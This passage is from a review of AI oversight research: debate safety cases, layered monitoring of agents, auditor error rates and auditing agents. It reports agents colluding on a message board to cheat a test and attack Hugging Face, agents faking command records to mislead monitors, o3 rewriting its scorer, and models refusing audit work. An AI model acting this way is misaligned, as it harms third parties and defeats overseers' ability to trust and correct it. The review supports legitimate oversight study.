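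| Behaviour stays the same in use | A theoretical argument about continued training | A test with a deployed system |
| Rare errors are tolerable | Reasoning about what an isolated agent could do | Evidence that harmful errors don't cluster |

Support for the second claim has grown the most since 2025, because of the corrected theorem for prover-estimator debate and evidence that a critic can sometimes help a weak judge. Neither adds much support for the other three claims, and the argument needs all four. A developer who was 90% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, would be only 66% sure of the conclusion.

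Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with 2025 techniques. They suggest combining such a case with independent evidence, such as tests that give the model a chance to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. They examine only research sabotage in detail and leave malicious code and escape from the data centre to separate arguments.

More broadly, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes many safety cases for AI alignment for trying to justify a system that already exists. In industries such as aviation, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies only partly to the debate case, which shapes how developers would train the agent, isolate it and keep correcting it. But it is a fair warning against treating the four claims as a checklist to complete just before release.

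The case also doesn't extend to settings where one bad action could be catastrophic. Retraining would come too late, and even a very low error rate might be too high. Buhl and colleagues suggest having debates evaluate many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but don't expect this to solve the problem completely. They think their design would mainly be useful for getting safety research from early, slightly superhuman systems under tight restrictions, so that better methods are ready before anyone has to rely on more powerful systems.

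## What the use of AI overseers in practice has shown

The debate safety case assumes that developers will keep checking an AI agent after they deploy it. Developers already do this with monitors, though without the debates. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes it as typical for one leading AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

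### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for signs of misconduct in a model's internal activity instead of its words. A model then reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent looks further, and an automated investigation follows. Finally, people aim to intervene before an incident gets worse.

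Checks are usually layered like this because a probe takes little enough computation to run on nearly everything, whereas an agent that investigates each case takes too much. Suppose there are four layers, each examines only what the layer before it flagged, and their errors are independent. If each layer passes on 10% of innocent cases and 90% of real misconduct, only 100 in a million innocent cases reach a person, but so does only 66% of the misconduct. The early layers therefore have to tolerate many false alarms, because later layers can't recover a case that an earlier one dropped.

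OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat it. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, which described an earlier version in March 2026, reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as other cases. A reader objected that this standard was easy to meet. Suppose agents misbehave blatantly 20 times and subtly 80 times, and employees notice only the blatant cases. A monitor that catches all the blatant cases and a quarter of the subtle ones will flag everything employees report while missing 60% of the misconduct. OpenAI's side replied that a model would first have to think up a way to evade the monitor, and that its written reasoning would probably reveal the plan.

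In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks testing the system as it stood on July 21, 2026, and found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed failures that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning everything an agent does during a task. A series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks innocent by itself. By October 2026, OpenAI was also monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the settings in which the company's most serious known incident of the year had developed.

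### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

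The incident bears on the dispute over whether large groups of AI systems would collude. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognized that doing so was outside their task. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. The group's large size didn't prevent collusion, but most of Drexler's other conditions for easy collusion were present. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, they could all use the same channel, they dealt with one another repeatedly, and the plan didn't depend on everyone taking part. However, nobody had assigned any of them to check the others. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their readiness to help.

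Wijk and colleagues, from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI to work out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed trees of sub-agents. The work used roughly $400,000 of API credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the excerpts made little sense out of context, so they had to take much of the analysis on trust.

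The investigators give three reasons for caution about using AI agents for analysis. The first is that the agents make mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. A search for transcripts in which agents had faked the record of their own commands found 96, but missed a case the investigators already knew about.

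The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent using the same model to review the episode, it gave a worse assessment, replying that the first agent might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

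The third reason is that the analysis agents might have lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating copies of itself. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have detected any.

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher, given enough time, would have avoided most of these mistakes. But the investigators had six days, and without AI they would have had to leave most of the transcripts unread. The broad findings are also more reliable than the anecdotes, because they are easier to check. To see whether their transcripts were complete, for example, the investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that sent them. A misleading summary of one agent's motives would be much harder to notice.

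The incident also gives some support to both sides of the exchange about OpenAI's earlier monitor. Many agents planned their cheating openly in their reasoning and made little apparent effort to disguise it, as one would expect from the reply from OpenAI's side. But some learned to make the transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the preparations were still visible in the transcripts, but they could have misled a monitor that relied only on the recorded commands.

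The investigation does not explain why OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the attack earlier, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave their effectiveness out of it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day, but Wijk and colleagues did not see that account before publication or check its claims.

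### How often AI auditors are wrong

The investigators had no answer key, so they could not measure how often their analysis agents were wrong. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured the error rates of AI auditors on MALT, a METR dataset of transcripts in which agents attempt software and research tasks. Human reviewers had already marked the misconduct in these transcripts. The auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested before, along with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

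The results depend on how many false alarms a developer will accept. In OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, the best auditors caught about 98% of the reward hacking and 71% to 81% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability, when they flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had changed the function that scored its work so that the work always passed, and had explained in its reasoning why this would succeed.

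Even a 5% false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because it applies to all the innocent runs, and most runs are innocent. The table applies the figures for reward hacking to 100,000 runs.

| Runs with reward hacking | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 100 | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 2% |

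If one run in a thousand involves cheating, people would have to investigate about 50 false alarms for each real case. The rarer the misconduct, the more a developer needs a second, more careful check to separate real alarms from false ones, which is presumably one reason for OpenAI's later layers.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. Such an estimate can correct for known errors. If an auditor catches a share t of misconduct and flags a share f of innocent runs, and it flags a share q of all runs, then the share that really involves misconduct is

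(q − f) / (t − f).

In the table's middle row, the auditor flags 5.93% of all runs, and the formula gives (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or 1%, which is correct. But when misconduct is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the auditor's false-alarm rate on a company's real traffic were 4% instead of the 5% measured in the lab, the same flags would mean that 2% of runs involved misconduct. The formula works better when misconduct is common, or for comparing two periods in which the auditor has the same error rates.

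The catch rates may also overstate how well the auditors perform. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces. Human reviewers also supplied the labels, so any misconduct subtle enough to fool them counts as innocent behaviour.

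Two of the most capable candidates, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have persuaded them, but they kept METR's original wording to make the results comparable. Similarly, filters meant to stop people using GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking interfered with Wijk and colleagues' analysis of a hack until OpenAI switched the filters off for them. Safeguards against misuse can therefore hinder oversight, since an auditor has to read about the conduct that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

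### When competitors test each other's models

Brin expects competitors to look harder than anyone else for one another's faults. OpenAI and Anthropic gave this idea a limited trial in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models for the tests and published their results at the same time.

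OpenAI and Anthropic each found faults in the other's models. OpenAI found the Claude models less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. But they did very well at following a developer's instructions when a user pressed them not to. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini too willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

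There is little sign that rivalry made the tests more searching. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed, unchanged, conversations that human testers had developed against its own models. A competitor determined to expose Claude would have adapted them to Claude. OpenAI also pointed out that errors by its automatic grader had made the Claude models look worse than they were in one jailbreak test. Anthropic was just as generous. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that the company found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models. This was good scientific conduct, but it looks more like cooperation than the rivalry Brin describes. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be fair and perhaps gentle.

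OpenAI gained something from the exchange, because Anthropic's tests covered unusual subjects, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", that OpenAI's own tests had not emphasized. But most of the weaknesses they revealed matched problems OpenAI was already working on. The benefit seems to have come from using different tests, which a neutral evaluator could also provide. To find out whether rivalry itself helps, somebody would have to give the same models to a competitor, a neutral evaluator and the developer's own staff, and compare what each found.

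Rivalry can also limit what a tester is allowed to see. The 2025 exercise used models that were already public, and OpenAI tested Claude through an interface open to any customer. By contrast, OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the raw reasoning of an unreleased model, which a company would probably not give a competitor. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose even greater access through "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims, and have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

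### Automated auditing agents

An auditing agent tries to provoke misconduct before a model is released, rather than waiting for it to occur as a monitor does. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives two reasons for automating audits. Human researchers may not have time to audit every new model, and nobody knows what an audit has missed. In an auditing game, which addresses the second problem, one team builds a model with a known fault, and auditors who don't know what the fault is try to find it.

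In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool whose AI agents create test environments for the model under audit. In a coding audit, for example, an agent might play an engineer who asks the model to repair a failing system, and see whether the model sabotages the work.

Anthropic has since tested its own pre-release audit in this way, using three saboteur models. The automated auditing agent exposed only one of them by itself. A human auditor found the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. The agent had produced the necessary evidence and helped narrow the search, but had not identified the two saboteurs from it. Three models are too few to give a reliable catch rate, but the result suggests that a clean report from an auditing agent is weak evidence of safety unless people have read some of the transcripts.

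Models may also behave well because they can tell that they are being audited. To measure how realistic Petri's coding audits were, Anthropic showed an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an audit transcript and a real one from its coding tool, Claude Code, and asked which looked more real. The judge chose the audit 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% of the time when the auditing agent had access to real system prompts, tools and code. Indistinguishable transcripts would give a figure of about 50%, so this judge could still often recognize the improved audits.

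Developers include auditing agents in their published assessments, but not as the only test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and use, and explains where each falls short. Real use can reveal problems that no auditor thought to look for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes using a reasoning model to study how users respond to an AI system and detect when the system has done something wrong. This method draws on the judgment of people outside the company, but it can find only faults that users react to.

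### What good monitoring requires

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Good monitoring has to detect honest mistakes as well as unauthorized actions and strategies, and do so in time to prevent harm. The primer adds that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

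monika_j and Hobbhahn break the problem into claims that an outsider could test. Monitors have to cover every setting in which a developer uses its agents, they have to be capable of detecting an agent that has gone rogue, and the monitors themselves have to be trustworthy. OpenAI's recent changes mostly improve coverage. Its simulated attacks bear on capability. The third claim has the least evidence behind it, particularly where the monitor is a close relative of the agent. Experiments have found that some models are lenient toward familiar text or trusted partners, and Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a company's model can fairly audit another from the same company.

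The published record cannot show how much harm monitoring prevents, because there is no comparison group to indicate how many incidents OpenAI would have had without its monitors. Counts of flagged cases don't measure this either, since if a monitor flags 50 cases one month and 100 the next, agents may be misbehaving twice as often, or the monitor may be catching twice the share of misconduct. Running the old and new monitors on the same recorded traffic would separate the two explanations, but only for misconduct that at least one of them detects. Researchers can also plant a known number of simulated cases and count how many the monitor finds, but they can only plant kinds of misconduct they have imagined.

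Developers also decide most of what becomes public. OpenAI set the dates that the Hugging Face investigation covered, which left out the agents' use of message boards in training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI was very forthcoming and removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But they acknowledge knowing, as they drafted their report, that it might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff, and search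 training data for similar incidents.

Many of the conditions that monitoring depends on are weakening, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which tracked them in AISI's tests of leading models before release. Some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected in May. A monitor that works well on this year's agents could therefore miss more next year if it is left unchanged.

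Monitoring also does not change an agent's aims, so an agent that a monitor stops will still have the same reasons to misbehave unless the developer retrains it. Retraining it on the monitor's verdicts could teach it to disguise its reasoning, as Rogero warned. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues think this may be one reason the agents in July did not disguise theirs. Developers who avoid such training have to correct a model's aims in some other way.
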